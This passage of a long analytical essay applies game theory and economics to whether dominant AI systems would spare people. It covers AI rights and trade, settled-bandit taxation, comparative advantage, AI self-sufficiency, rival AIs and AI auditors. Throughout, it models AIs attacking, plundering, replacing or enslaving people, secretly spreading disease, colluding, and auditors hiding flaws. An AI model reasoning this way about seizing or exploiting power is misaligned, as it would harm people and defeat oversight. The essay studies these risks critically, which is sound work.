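This keeps the peace only as long as people continue to exploit the AIs. AIs facing exploitation get 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by rebelling, and people get more from exploiting obedient AIs than from leaving them alone. But if people became kinder and left the AIs to their own goals, the AIs could get 5,000 by attacking.

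The peace is also fragile. The right moves 1,500 from people to the AIs, out of the 5,000 that people would have got by attacking AIs that didn't fight back. The transfer has to be worth more than 1,000 to the AIs, or they rebel, and it has to leave people with more than 3,000, or they would rather leave the AIs alone. Any amount between 1,000 and 2,000 meets both conditions. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no amount meets both, because giving the AIs even 1,001 would leave people with 2,998.

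Even a transfer of the right size might not last. People lose whatever the AIs gain from this right, so people always have a reason to withdraw it. AIs that expect them to withdraw it are in the same position as in the first game.

### Many small trades

Salib and Goldstein hope that ordinary contracts can keep the peace between people and AIs. An AI might, for example, offer a company a new vaccine in exchange for time on its computers. A contract not to attack each other wouldn't work, because whoever broke it would also destroy the courts that could enforce it.

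Without enforceable contracts, this trade is a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides deliver, each gets 3. If one side takes the goods and doesn't pay, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing, so neither dares to go first and both end up with 1. If a court makes the cheat pay, each side is left with 2 after legal costs. Honest dealing brings each side 3, so neither gains by cheating.

For their contracts to be worth signing, AIs would also need the rights to own property and to sue. If they couldn't own property, anyone could take what they earn, including the company that built them. If they couldn't sue people who damage or rob them, an offer from a person might amount to a threat. Corporations can already make contracts, own property and sue.

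The gains from trade can add up to more than the 5,000 at stake in a war, because a war can happen only once and trade can continue for as long as both sides exist. At a gain of 3 per trade, each side has 5,001 after 1,667 trades. The large game then looks like this.

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

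Salib and Goldstein cite research on Indian cities as evidence that trade discourages violence. Cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other tend to have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment where Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But people can come to like or trust those they trade with, so these findings may partly reflect changed attitudes. The studies didn't test whether trade would restrain a stronger party incapable of sympathy.

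### How much patience and trust the trades require

The figure of 1,667 trades leaves out discounting. Discounting can make any number of trades insufficient, though Salib and Goldstein comment that it would generally just mean more trades were needed. If δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3 / (1 − δ).

| Discount factor per trade | Value of trading forever | Compared with 5,000 from attacking |
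|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | Far less |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | Less |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 | Equal |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | Far more |

How much patience this requires depends on how often the parties trade. If they trade once a day, a factor of 0.9994 means giving next year's gains about 80% of the weight of this year's, which is not unusually patient. The same factor means hardly discounting at all if they trade only once a year. Distrust has the same effect as impatience. Even for a perfectly patient AI, a 0.06% chance at each trade that people will revoke its rights is enough to cancel out the advantage of trading.

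Patience favours peace in Salib and Goldstein's model, whereas in Saklakov's the patient AI was the dangerous one. Saklakov's AI gets the benefits of takeover gradually, as income in every later period, while Salib and Goldstein's AIs get the whole prize at once. If victory instead brought them an income of more than 3 per period forever, patience would no longer favour peace. Whether patient AIs are safe to trade with therefore depends on whether they would earn more from trading with people or from having the world's resources to themselves.

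The model also treats the 5,000 as an attacker's total payoff, even if the attack comes after years of trade. An AI that had already earned 5,001 from trade would therefore be left with only 5,000 if it attacked. A real attacker would presumably keep its earnings, so only the expected gains from future trades could deter it. With these payoffs, peace would be secure only while both sides expected at least another 1,667 trades.

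Each side must also believe that the other will choose trade. In the last game, if people are going to attack, the AIs do better to attack as well, so mutual attack is still a stable outcome. If trade is worth 6,000 in total, the AIs do better by trading only if they think people are more than 50% likely to trade. If trade is worth 10,000, a 17% chance is enough, but if it is worth 5,001, they need to be 99.9% sure.

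Salib and Goldstein see law partly as a signal that people mean to cooperate with AIs. Granting AIs rights early would send that signal because people would be giving up the power to make AIs work for nothing while they still had it. The companies building AIs would also lose ownership of their product. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2025 interview for the podcast AXRP, the host Daniel Filan suggested that nobody might then pay to create such systems. Salib answered that an AI could owe its creators perhaps 15 or 20% of its revenue until they had earned a capped return.

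### Whether most goals fit inside the law

Matthew Barnett, a writer on the economics of AI, extended Salib and Goldstein's argument to AIs with almost any goal. He expects AI agents with goals of their own to appear before any of them could take over the world. Since they couldn't win by force, they would try to escape or ask for more freedom. If people always refuse, the AIs have a reason to hide what they want, and people have to keep finding better ways to catch them.

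Barnett's example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it can own property, it can openly buy wire and set up a factory. Fraud or violence could get it shut down and end its paperclip production, so an AI of roughly human ability does better by obeying the law. Barnett excludes AIs that want to rob or hurt people for its own sake, but he thinks these are a small minority of possible AIs. He adds that humans would lose little from the policy if AIs turned out to be well aligned, since the AIs could give their earnings to people.

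A critic replied that the law always forbids something an AI could use. The paperclip maker does better with property than without it, and better still if it can also start a pandemic when that would help its business. Suppose that secretly releasing a disease would double its wealth, but that it has a 40% chance of being caught and losing everything. On average, it would end up with 1.2 times its current wealth. The chance of being caught would have to be above 50% to deter it.

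Barnett answered that people rarely bother with such schemes because societies have learned to punish them, and that if cheating reliably worked, it would spread until it became normal. That is a fair explanation of why most people don't cheat, but it makes the peace depend on effective policing. Legal rights give an AI something to lose if it is caught cheating, but they don't make it easier to catch.

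### Whether property would arm the AIs

AIs with legal rights could use their earnings to buy computing power, political influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could make rights harmful, but only if an AI of moderate power receives rights, uses them to grow stronger, and becomes so strong that it neither fears a war nor gains from trade. They think rights would still reduce the danger overall, because in their model an AI of moderate power without rights attacks almost at once.

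That conclusion depends heavily on the first game. Suppose people have an even chance in a war today and no chance in a war after the AIs have grown rich. If war is certain without rights, people have a 50% chance of surviving as a free species, and granting rights improves that chance as long as a later war is less than 50% likely. But if there is only a 40% chance of war without rights, their chance is already 80%, and rights help only if a later war is less than 20% likely. Anyone who thinks people could keep such AIs under control for a while has much less reason to grant them rights.

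Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs would need human oversight to improve their own abilities, could not spend money on weapons or political influence, and would have to report what they used their computing power for. Penalties would depend on how much an offence helped an AI become ungovernable, even if it had not yet hurt anyone. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs a right to copy themselves freely and a general right to privacy.

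In the interview, Salib argued that property makes duties like these easier to enforce. While an AI owns nothing, people can do little to punish it short of retraining it or turning it off. Once it has money, they can fine it in proportion to the offence. He compared such an AI to Jeff Bezos, who puts up with many laws because access to markets is worth far more to him than emptying Amazon's accounts and fleeing to Russia.

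Filan raised a harder problem, which is that AIs will probably improve faster than people can. People would then have the reason to attack early that Goldstein described, and the AIs would want to attack before people did. Asked how worried one should be about trade leading to war in this way, Salib said "medium worried". He agreed that if both sides could foresee a date after which trade would no longer be worthwhile, they would reason backward from that date and war would start now. For peace to last, both have to believe that trade might continue indefinitely. Filan asked whether, in that case, people should avoid investigating whether it will.

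Salib's more serious answer was that people could use the early years, when trade is clearly worthwhile, to shape the later ones. For instance, they might grant rights only to AIs that accept limits on how fast AI improves. He acknowledged that this might not work, and that the model is very simple, with two players and no discounting. Filan pointed out that even with trade, AIs might find people worth hiring only at wages too low to live on, and Salib agreed that this could happen.

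Salib used Guatemala to show that strength doesn't always lead to conquest. The United States could seize the country's natural resources without serious military resistance, but it buys Guatemalan coffee instead, because conquest would have drawbacks and trade works well. In 1954, however, the Central Intelligence Agency organised the overthrow of Guatemala's elected government, which had taken unused land from an American fruit company for redistribution. Trade continued and most Guatemalans kept their property, but the country lost its say over its own government. In Bales's terms, people might likewise avoid incapacitation by AI systems but still suffer domination.

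### Who would enforce the law on people's behalf

Fines work only as long as someone can collect them. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose founding law lets mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions. Nobody can say when or how that law would fail, but it is safe to predict that humans would soon be running the city. They expect a law that leaves people in charge of much stronger AIs to fail too.

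Hanson's pensioners would have less than the mice do, because they would own a modest share and govern nobody. Salib has also accepted that AIs might come to own almost everything, while people remained very rich by today's standards. But even a modest share needs protection, and once human police and courts can't compel AIs, only other AIs could provide it. Salib and Goldstein's game can't show whether they would, because it treats all AIs as a single player.

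The case for law therefore depends on Grace's second reason. Taking people's property has to make the AIs' own property less safe, and the AIs have to know it. This could happen, for example, if AIs had lent money to people, owned companies jointly with them and bought insurance from them, because confiscating people's assets would then leave many AIs with losses.

Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition as an example of how such damage can spread. The Inquisition confiscated the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Anyone who had lent money to a merchant it imprisoned could not get the money back, so foreigners became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchant. The Inquisition carried on anyway, because it kept what it seized and the king and the nobility could do little to stop it. So damage to the law protects a minority only if the people who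 suffer from that damage can stop the robbery.

A bloc of AIs would also have time to call in its loans and sell its shares in human companies before taking anything from people, so it would lose little by then excluding them.

Grace's remedy was to avoid a clear division between humans and robots. She favoured a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures, all living under the same rules, and thought it would be a terrible mistake to give the two groups different laws from the start. Salib and Goldstein's safeguards do give them different laws, placing duties on AIs that no person has and withholding rights that people enjoy. Those safeguards might keep AIs from becoming so strong that they no longer need people, but they would also give every AI, whatever its goals, the same reason to prefer a law made without people.

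## The case that a dominant AI would still gain by sparing people

Even if no court can compel a superintelligence and no other AI will defend people against it, it may have a selfish reason to leave them something. People who lose everything this year will produce little next year, so an AI that wants what they make could lose by taking too much. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, tests the limits of this argument by removing people's defences one at a time. His AI gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc, so it must buy it or steal it.

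### Punishment and flight

In the first model, people have a government that can take the zinc back and punish the thief when that is worth the cost. If a theft costs them 10 and a sanction costs 6, the AI expects punishment and buys its zinc. If the sanction costs 14, people let the theft go, much as cities tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. When the threat works, people sell at the market price, their best result in any of the models.

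In the second model, the AI is too strong to punish, but its neighbours are equally strong. People can move some of their zinc production into a rival AI's territory, so the local AI must choose between stealing everything and "skimming", which means taking little enough that people stay.

Thompson took this idea from the economist Charles Tiebout. Towns have trouble finding out which public services people want, because anyone who admits to wanting a service may have to pay for it. Tiebout (1956) argued in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* that people reveal what they want by moving to the town that suits them best.

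If people can leave, an AI can take only about as much from them as they would lose elsewhere. If the nearest rival would take 40 of every 100 units, the local AI can take 40, or somewhat more because moving is expensive. Thompson therefore has to suppose that the rival takes less than everything, perhaps because it needs little zinc or is kinder. If the AIs agreed to take the same share, people would gain nothing by moving.

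Tiebout's conditions were also demanding. His residents could move freely, knew what every town offered and had many towns to choose from. They lived on dividends, so no job tied them to a place. People living under a handful of AIs might have few choices and poor information, and those whose work depends on a fixed resource, such as a mine, couldn't take it with them if they left.

### A stake in next year's output

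In Thompson's third model, people are trapped under one AI, or under several that act as one. The model draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who was puzzled that people would prefer one thief to another. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) describes the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who in the 1920s taxed his subjects heavily and used his army to suppress bandits. Most of them apparently thought he was much better than the bandits.

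A roving bandit takes whatever he can carry and leaves, so he loses nothing if his victims stop working. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can rob the same people every year, so he gains when they have a reason to work and save. Olson called this stake an encompassing interest and compared the settled bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

A dominant AI that spares people because it profits from their work could still take much of what they produce. Suppose people would produce 100 units without taxes, and each percentage point of tax lowers their output by 1 unit. The AI would collect the most with a 50% tax, which would reduce output to 50 units and give the AI 25 of them.

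| Tax rate | Output | The ruler gets | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 16 |

A ruler who cares only about revenue sets the tax rate at 50%. He collects 1 more than he would at 40%, but his subjects keep 11 less. Olson thought that the Bourbon kings of France, the Habsburg kings of Spain and the late Roman Empire had all raised taxes to about the revenue-maximizing level or beyond. He argued that a ruling majority chooses a lower rate because its members also earn a living in the economy that taxes shrink. An AI that owned part of people's businesses would have a similar reason to tax less. If it received a fifth of their after-tax income in this example, the rate that maximized its total income would drop from 50% to 37.5%.

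Thompson's AI compares a steady tax with a single great theft. Let S be what it gets by taking everything now, T the regular tax, s the yearly income after it has taken everything, and δ its discount factor. Taxing forever is worth

T / (1 − δ)

and taking everything is worth

S + δs / (1 − δ)

Taxing is at least as good when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is the extra gain this year from theft. The left side is the drop in income that follows, discounted by one year. (Thompson's second model has the same condition, with s as the income left after people flee.)

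Suppose S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5. The condition becomes 95δ ≥ 70, so the AI spares people if δ is at least about 0.74. When δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and theft is worth 145. When δ is 0.5, theft is worth 105 and taxing is worth 60.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this condition easily, because software with backups has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies ahead of it. He concludes that it would rule as a "rational autocrat". In his account, the worst outcome requires that people can't impose sanctions, that they can't leave, and that the AI is short-sighted. Building AIs to care only about the near future would give them less use for long schemes, but it could therefore backfire if one of them came to dominate anyway.

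But backups don't protect a ruler from its enemies. Olson stressed that an autocrat who doesn't expect to last behaves like a roving bandit, and he thought there were almost countless examples of kings and dictators who seized property or repudiated loans. Suppose an AI has a discount factor of 0.99 but expects a 26% chance each year of losing control. It then weighs next year's income at 0.99 × 0.74, or 0.733, which is just below the threshold, so it takes everything. A resistance movement that threatens the AI's rule but can't end it quickly could therefore lead the AI to plunder the people it would otherwise have spared.

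*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, doubts that real dictators resemble Olson's profit-seeking bandit, citing Stalin and Mao. A superintelligence might fit the theory better, since it would presumably make fewer mistakes about its own interests, though those interests may not include human output.

Thompson adds that the AI might limit its own power, for example with a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share. This could persuade people to build more mines, and the AI would then collect more. Olson was less hopeful about such promises, because no court can enforce them against a ruler who can overrule it, so subjects never fully believe them. He knew of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had respected their subjects' property and contracts. In his view, secure rights emerged where there was a balance of power among rival leaders.

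### Payment in advance

The last model removes the AI's stake in the future. The AI gets one chance to deal with people, perhaps because many AIs claim the same zinc and none expects to keep its claim. Taxing people is then pointless, and the AI will steal any zinc they have stockpiled.

Their remedy is to keep no stock that could be stolen. Thompson borrowed it from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson, 2007), which uses the reports of about 20 European travellers to study trade in west central Africa in the later nineteenth century. Armed caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, came inland for ivory, rubber and beeswax. They were often stronger than the villages they visited, and no government had authority over both. So villagers left the rubber in the forest until a caravan had paid them in cloth, alcohol or tobacco, and delivered it months or years later. A caravan that attacked would find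 little to steal. Once a caravan had paid, it needed the villagers alive to deliver what they owed, and it would sometimes punish other traders who wronged them.

In Thompson's version, people produce only what they need to live unless the AI pays them in advance to produce zinc as well. Suppose trading with them is worth 50 to the AI and using its time elsewhere is worth 40. Because the zinc arrives later, the AI pays only if it values later gains at 80% or more of present ones. Otherwise it ignores people, and they continue to produce just enough to live on.

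In Leeson's history, credit did little to stop raiders who wanted slaves, because villagers could leave ivory and rubber uncollected but couldn't make themselves disappear. References to credit are rare in the first half of the nineteenth century and common in the second, after the abolition of the Angolan slave trade in 1836 made slaves less important. Villages that held much of their wealth in slaves and livestock remained exposed to impatient caravans, and they charged patient caravans a tribute to help cover the losses.

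An AI might also want things that people can't withhold. People can keep unmined zinc from a thief who needs miners by refusing to mine it, but an AI that can mine the ore itself doesn't need their cooperation.

### How well people would live

| People's position | What restrains the AI | Result if the restraint works | Result if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can punish | Sanctions | They sell at the market price | The AI steals and people bear it |
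| They can leave | Losing producers to a rival | The AI takes a share, limited by what a rival would take | The AI takes everything, and those who leave lose a share to the rival |
| They are trapped | Next year's output | The AI takes the share that brings it most | The AI takes everything, then whatever little people still make |
| The AI has no future stake in them | They hold back production | The AI pays in advance | They live at subsistence and the AI ignores them |

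In Thompson's payoffs, people whom the AI pays in advance get exactly what they got in the first model, although he describes human welfare as getting worse with each step. He doesn't model how the two sides would haggle over the price. Leeson pointed out that a caravan with no competitors could have paid villagers barely more than they would earn from subsistence, and an AI without rivals could do the same. Some of the villagers he describes did much better, because traders had brought them so much cloth that they asked for high prices or refused to sell.

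The third case comes closest to the situation in the title of Bostrom's book, and even if the AI is restrained there, people remain its subjects. In Bales's terms, they avoid incapacitation but suffer both domination and disenfranchisement. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people, but argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised the value of what it could extract, and would avoid cruelty that lowered output. By the same reasoning, the owner would be cruel wherever cruelty raised output, and would have no reason to provide for anyone too old or too ill to work.

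### When machines can do the work

All of this assumes that the AI loses a lot when people stop producing. Thompson makes that assumption by ranking T, the tax, above s, the income left after a total confiscation. The test below, which is not in his paper, drops that assumption. It keeps S at 100 and T at 30 and lets s rise, as it would if robots could run the mines after people lost them.

| Yearly income after taking everything | Discount factor needed to spare people |
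|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 30 or more | No value is high enough |

If robots bring in 30, they match what the tax brought in, and the AI also keeps the 100 it seized at the start. Sparing people is then not worthwhile for the AI, however patient it is.

Robots weaken the AI's reason to spare people only if they need something that people hold. If the AI could put robots to work in an empty desert, it would collect their output as well as the tax on people, and confiscation would add little. The danger comes from robots that could use the same mines, farmland and electricity as people and produce more for the AI than people pay it in tax.

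A patient AI also has a reason to create the replacements. Suppose it can spend 200 once to build machines that earn 40 a year from what it has taken. It now has three choices.

| Discount factor | Tax forever | Take everything | Take everything and build machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 105 | −60 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 145 | 260 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 195 | 660 |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 595 | 3,860 |

With these numbers, the AI spares people only if its discount factor lies between about 0.74 and 0.93. A less patient AI plunders them, and a more patient one replaces them. Thompson's argument that a superintelligence would look far ahead is therefore a reason to expect it to replace people once machines can take over their work at a bearable cost. The AI could also go on taxing people while it built the machines, then confiscate everything when the machines were ready. People who expected this would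 have little reason to invest in new mines, so the tax might bring in less even before the machines arrived.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

One reply is that people would remain useful however good the machines became. Thompson argues that an AI that is better than people at mining zinc might still leave the mining to them because the AI, unlike people, has more valuable things to do with its time, such as designing nanomachines.

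An AI that is better than people at every task can still gain by trading with them, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can write 100 programs or inspect 20 roofs in an hour, while a person can write 1 program or inspect 2 roofs. The AI gives up 5 programs for each roof it inspects, while the person gives up only half a program. If the AI gives the person 3 programs per roof, it gets two roofs inspected for 6 programs instead of giving up 10, and the person ends the hour with 6 programs instead of 1. Both would gain at any rate of exchange between half a program and 5 programs per roof.

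This doesn't show that the person can live on what he earns. If the AI's time costs $1 an hour, the AI can inspect roofs for 5 cents each, and nobody will pay a person more than that. He therefore earns at most 10 cents an hour, or 80 cents for an eight-hour day. That is ten times the 8 cents a day he would earn writing programs, but he would still starve if food and shelter cost $10 a day.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains why wages might fall that far. AI that can do every job amounts to a huge increase in the number of workers, and each extra worker adds less when they all share the same factories and land. Wages in such a model depend on how fast each input to production grows. For example, suppose output depends on labour, capital and land with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the number of workers rises 100-fold and nothing else changes, wages fall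 by 84%. If capital also rises 100-fold, wages fall by 37%, because land is still fixed. A rise of about 58% in general productivity would offset that 37% fall, and a large increase in the number of AI researchers could well produce one.

For that reason Epoch AI expects wages to hold up for a while, but it is pessimistic about what happens when technology nears its physical limits. AI systems would then bid up the price of land and energy, and a person might not earn enough to buy food grown on land that could hold computers. The essay gives roughly a one in three chance that wages crash below subsistence within 20 years and two in three within 100. These guesses allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer people.

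*AGI will not make labor worthless* is more hopeful. It argues that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI systems, and that people will own the AIs and spend part of the proceeds on things other people make. It concedes that comparative advantage alone doesn't guarantee a wage that buys enough food. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes that concession its main point, using the example of horses, which people still keep, largely for fun, but in far smaller numbers than before the car. People can't count on owning the AIs in Thompson's third case, where the AI decides who owns what.

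Trade might also be less attractive to people than the roof example suggests. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models how money circulates among people, ordinary AI agents and much more powerful ones. In equilibrium, the weaker agents don't buy from the powerful ones and so get no benefit from them. Whether buying is worthwhile in the model depends on where the money flows afterwards as well as on whether the purchase is a bargain. If people and a superintelligence had little to do with each other, the superintelligence would have no stake in people's prosperity.

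The larger gap in the argument is that comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, and assumes each side keeps what it has. A dominant AI could instead take what people have. Suppose dealing with a family on a plot of land yields the AI 30 a year, and solar panels on the same plot would yield 45. The AI gains from dealing with the family, but gains more by removing them. Here s exceeds T, and the family's skill at inspecting roofs doesn't change that.

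Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people, and suggests that people might bribe it to limit the harm it does them, such as pollution. He reasons that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to do so. But a bribe would work only if people had something the AI wanted, and Thompson has already assumed that they don't.

### What AI still needs people for

For now, AI systems depend on people for almost everything physical. AI Impacts, a research group, observed that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself too, because people run the power plants. It is unclear how many people AI needs or how long it will need them.

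In a January 2026 post, Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. It would have to repair its own power supply and buildings to stay running. It would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres and power stations in order to grow. Cotra thinks AI could reach this point within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

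The journalist Timothy B. Lee sees less than a 10% chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. He and Cotra explain their reasons in a 2026 debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, and they disagree most about robots and about knowledge that nobody has written down.

Lee doubts that robot bodies are close to good enough. Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick things up without crushing them, and a human body can work for decades while repairing itself. A prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. He had seen something similar with sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed to work well six years earlier but still weren't everywhere. He blamed upkeep and thin profits. Cotra thinks the robots' main weakness is their "brains", which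 are improving quickly.

Chip factories depend on thousands of specialists who know which settings prevent which faults on each machine. Lee thinks that if they all vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this work because chips are so profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn it by trial and error.

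Lee expects robots to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs and leave people to do the rest, such as fixing the robot or climbing the telephone pole. That would keep s low for a long time, since a mine that runs without people 99% of the time still stops if nobody handles the other 1%. But he also thinks AI could run a society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. He thinks this could happen a decade or more before robots could replace those people, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

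Both said they would watch the number and quality of humanoid robots. Shipments passed 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly 300% more than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Counterpoint expected more than 50,000 for the year. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reported that a Chinese industry body counted over 40,000 in the same six months. Definitions may explain part of the gap, because manufacturers dispute whether a robot on wheels counts as humanoid.

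Few of these humanoid robots replace workers so far. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) breaks down Counterpoint's figures by use. Entertainment accounts for 33.6%, data collection and research for 27%, manufacturing for 12.8%, and logistics for 4.9%. On the lower count, about 3,900 of the robots shipped in half a year went to factories and warehouses.

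If it lasts, the growth rate matters more than the current number of shipments. Starting from 50,000 a year, shipments would pass 10 million in 2031 if they tripled annually, or in 2034 if they doubled. Those dates fit Cotra's forecast better than Lee's. However, industries rarely keep up such growth from a tiny base, and robots that entertain crowds at trade fairs are weak evidence of whether the next ones can maintain a power station.

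The milestone that matters for people's safety is AI taking control, which also comes before full self-sufficiency. Cotra notes that AI systems might take and keep control of the world while still relying on people for physical tasks. That reliance would rule out killing everyone, but it would allow everything in Thompson's third case.

An AI that needs some people does not need all of them. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently keep the world's AI systems running, though she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and count them. Fifty million would be about 0.6% of humanity, not including the farmers and doctors those workers rely on. She warns that once the number fell to thousands, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to keep the systems running.

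## The case that rival AI systems would check one another

People who can't punish an AI and make nothing it needs might still be safe if other AIs restrained it. In Thompson's models, a rival AI gives people somewhere to flee. A stronger claim is that rivals would prevent any one AI from seizing power, because they would all lose if it did.

### Why rivals would resist

Suppose one AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and an equally strong AI's goal is to make as many pencils as possible. If either took control of the world's factories, the other would get almost nothing, so each has a reason to watch its rival and resist the first attempt to take power, even if neither cares about people. With a dozen such AIs, one that tried to take over would face eleven opponents.

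People could also choose sides. At the start they own most of the land, power stations and computers, so an AI that wants to stop a rival would find them useful allies. The essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* predicts the opposite, but a commenter beneath it argued that AIs that care about people even a little could form a coalition around that shared concern. The remaining AIs, with wholly alien goals, would share only ambition and band together out of necessity. The commenter compared the two groups to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War, and thought the Axis powers would almost certainly have fought each other if they had won.

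*Welcome New Players*, a book chapter on AI from the Foresight Institute, proposes treating AIs as the US Constitution treats officials. The framers gave each official as little power as the job required and set institutions against one another, accepting slow government to avoid tyranny. The chapter argues that an AI that is one small player among many can use the others' work to pursue its own goals, so it has an interest in upholding the rules that make this possible. It quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who compared many AIs stopping a few bad actors to the way most people contain the occasional criminal. He thought this was far more likely than a single AI being a billion times more powerful than anything else.

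Altman's comparison holds only if bad AIs are rare. Society can restrain criminals because most people aren't criminals, but a flaw in a widely used training method could make most AIs misaligned at once.

The novelist David Brin (2026) argues in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* that history shows only one way to restrain kings, priests and demagogues, which is for powerful parties to hold one another to account. Markets, courts and science all rely on competitors who gain by exposing each other's errors. Brin wants AIs varied enough to check one another in the same way. He thinks they might choose this arrangement for themselves, because open competition has produced far more wealth and discovery than rule from the top. An AI that saw no sign of other civilisations in the universe might also conclude that most of them had fallen under a single authority and stagnated.

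Brin acknowledges that an AI can divide itself into separate units at will, but may find it hard to keep them separate enough to really compete. He also says competition breaks down unless somebody makes rules for it, and he hopes for an overseer that intervenes very little. If people could no longer fill that role, the strongest AIs would write the rules meant to restrain them.

### AIs that audit other AIs

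Developers can deliberately create rivalry by rewarding some AIs for finding fault with others. Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this "AI checks and balances". An AI that finds a security hole might keep quiet about it in case it proves useful later. But an AI trained only to find and patch such holes gains more by reporting one than by almost anything else it could do. If several of these AIs compete, and each gets credit only for holes the others missed, an AI has little to gain by keeping quiet, because another may report the hole anyway. Other AIs could criticise proposed plans, conduct random audits, or search a model's internal workings for signs of dangerous aims.

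Planted faults could make such audits more reliable. In Agarwal and colleagues' inspection game, an auditor that expects honest answers has little reason to keep checking. With the figures used earlier, the auditor gains 10 from catching a fault and loses 1 for each inspection, so checking every answer is worthwhile once more than 10% contain a fault, whether real or planted. Planted faults also test the auditor's honesty. If nine faults in ten are planted and the auditor can't tell which, an auditor that lets one through as a favour to another AI has a 90% chance of being caught.

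Karnofsky sees two ways the arrangement could fail. The auditors might have unintended aims of their own, which they could serve best by not warning people about the most important problems. Or people might be unable to follow the argument between two AIs, like an eight-year-old who asks one adult whether another is lying and then has to judge the quarrel. For the first problem, he suggests using auditors that differ greatly from one another, including some weaker and less dangerous systems, so that a deceptive AI has to fool all of them. He warns, however, that if developers keep building more capable AIs, such methods could work well for a long time and then fail without anyone noticing.

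### AI as a fourth power

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose that law and policy treat certain AI systems as a fourth power in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. They count an AI system as an actor when others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and can't easily bypass it, as with a fraud detector that freezes bank accounts. They make no claim about whether such systems are conscious. Courts came to treat companies as actors for similarly practical reasons.

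They distinguish five kinds of power: economic power, control of information, influence over how people interpret it, authority that people accept as legitimate, and physical force. They think AI's power is most visible today in the two that concern information. Each of the four actors can check the others, and the table gives their examples involving AI.

| Actor | How it can check AI | How AI can check it |
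|---|---|---|
| People | Refusing to adopt it, steering it with prompts, union campaigns against its use | Manipulating choices, eroding attention, polarising norms |
| The state | Laws, bans, export controls, nationalisation, kill switches | Moving faster than regulation, undermining legitimacy with misinformation |
| Businesses | Owning it, controlling its training data, limiting its capabilities | Automating decisions, manipulating prices, displacing workers |

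Like Foresight, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues borrow from James Madison, an architect of the US Constitution. They would spread some powers widely. Local communities could veto the use of an AI system, public and private models would compete, and an AI's authority to make decisions would expire unless someone renewed it. They would centralize other powers. Independent bodies could demand evidence from AI developers, and the law could bar AI from deciding matters such as criminal sentences and asylum claims.

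The proposal assumes a liberal democracy with working institutions, and it does not settle who should be accountable for harm an AI causes. Its checks on AI, such as a kill switch, also work only while people are able to use them. The framework allows for many different AI systems, but its table of checks puts them all in one category, so it barely addresses whether one AI would restrain another.

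The constitutional comparison has a weakness too. Peter McCluskey observes in his Bayesian Investor post on overconfident AIs that the US Constitution works partly because politicians have limited ability to collude. The officials Madison had in mind also had to live under any tyranny they allowed, whereas AIs could share power among themselves and impose the tyranny only on people.

### Whether only a superintelligence can stop another

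Carlsmith hopes that other AIs will keep any single AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. But he also finds it worryingly plausible, though not obvious, that only superintelligent agents can stop another superintelligent agent from gaining such an advantage.

If the hypothesis is true, people need at least two superintelligences, and then have to worry about what they could do together. Any group of AIs able to restrain the most powerful one could probably take over with its help, so people would be safe only as long as the AIs did not combine.

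The hypothesis would be false if large numbers of slightly weaker AIs could do the guarding. It would help them that recognising an attack is usually easier than inventing one. Some guards might be programs that aren't agents, since a program could be superhuman at finding software flaws without having any goals that would lead it to betray people. Defence might also take fewer resources than attack in some fields, and AIs that had no private way to communicate might fail to collude even if colluding would serve their goals.

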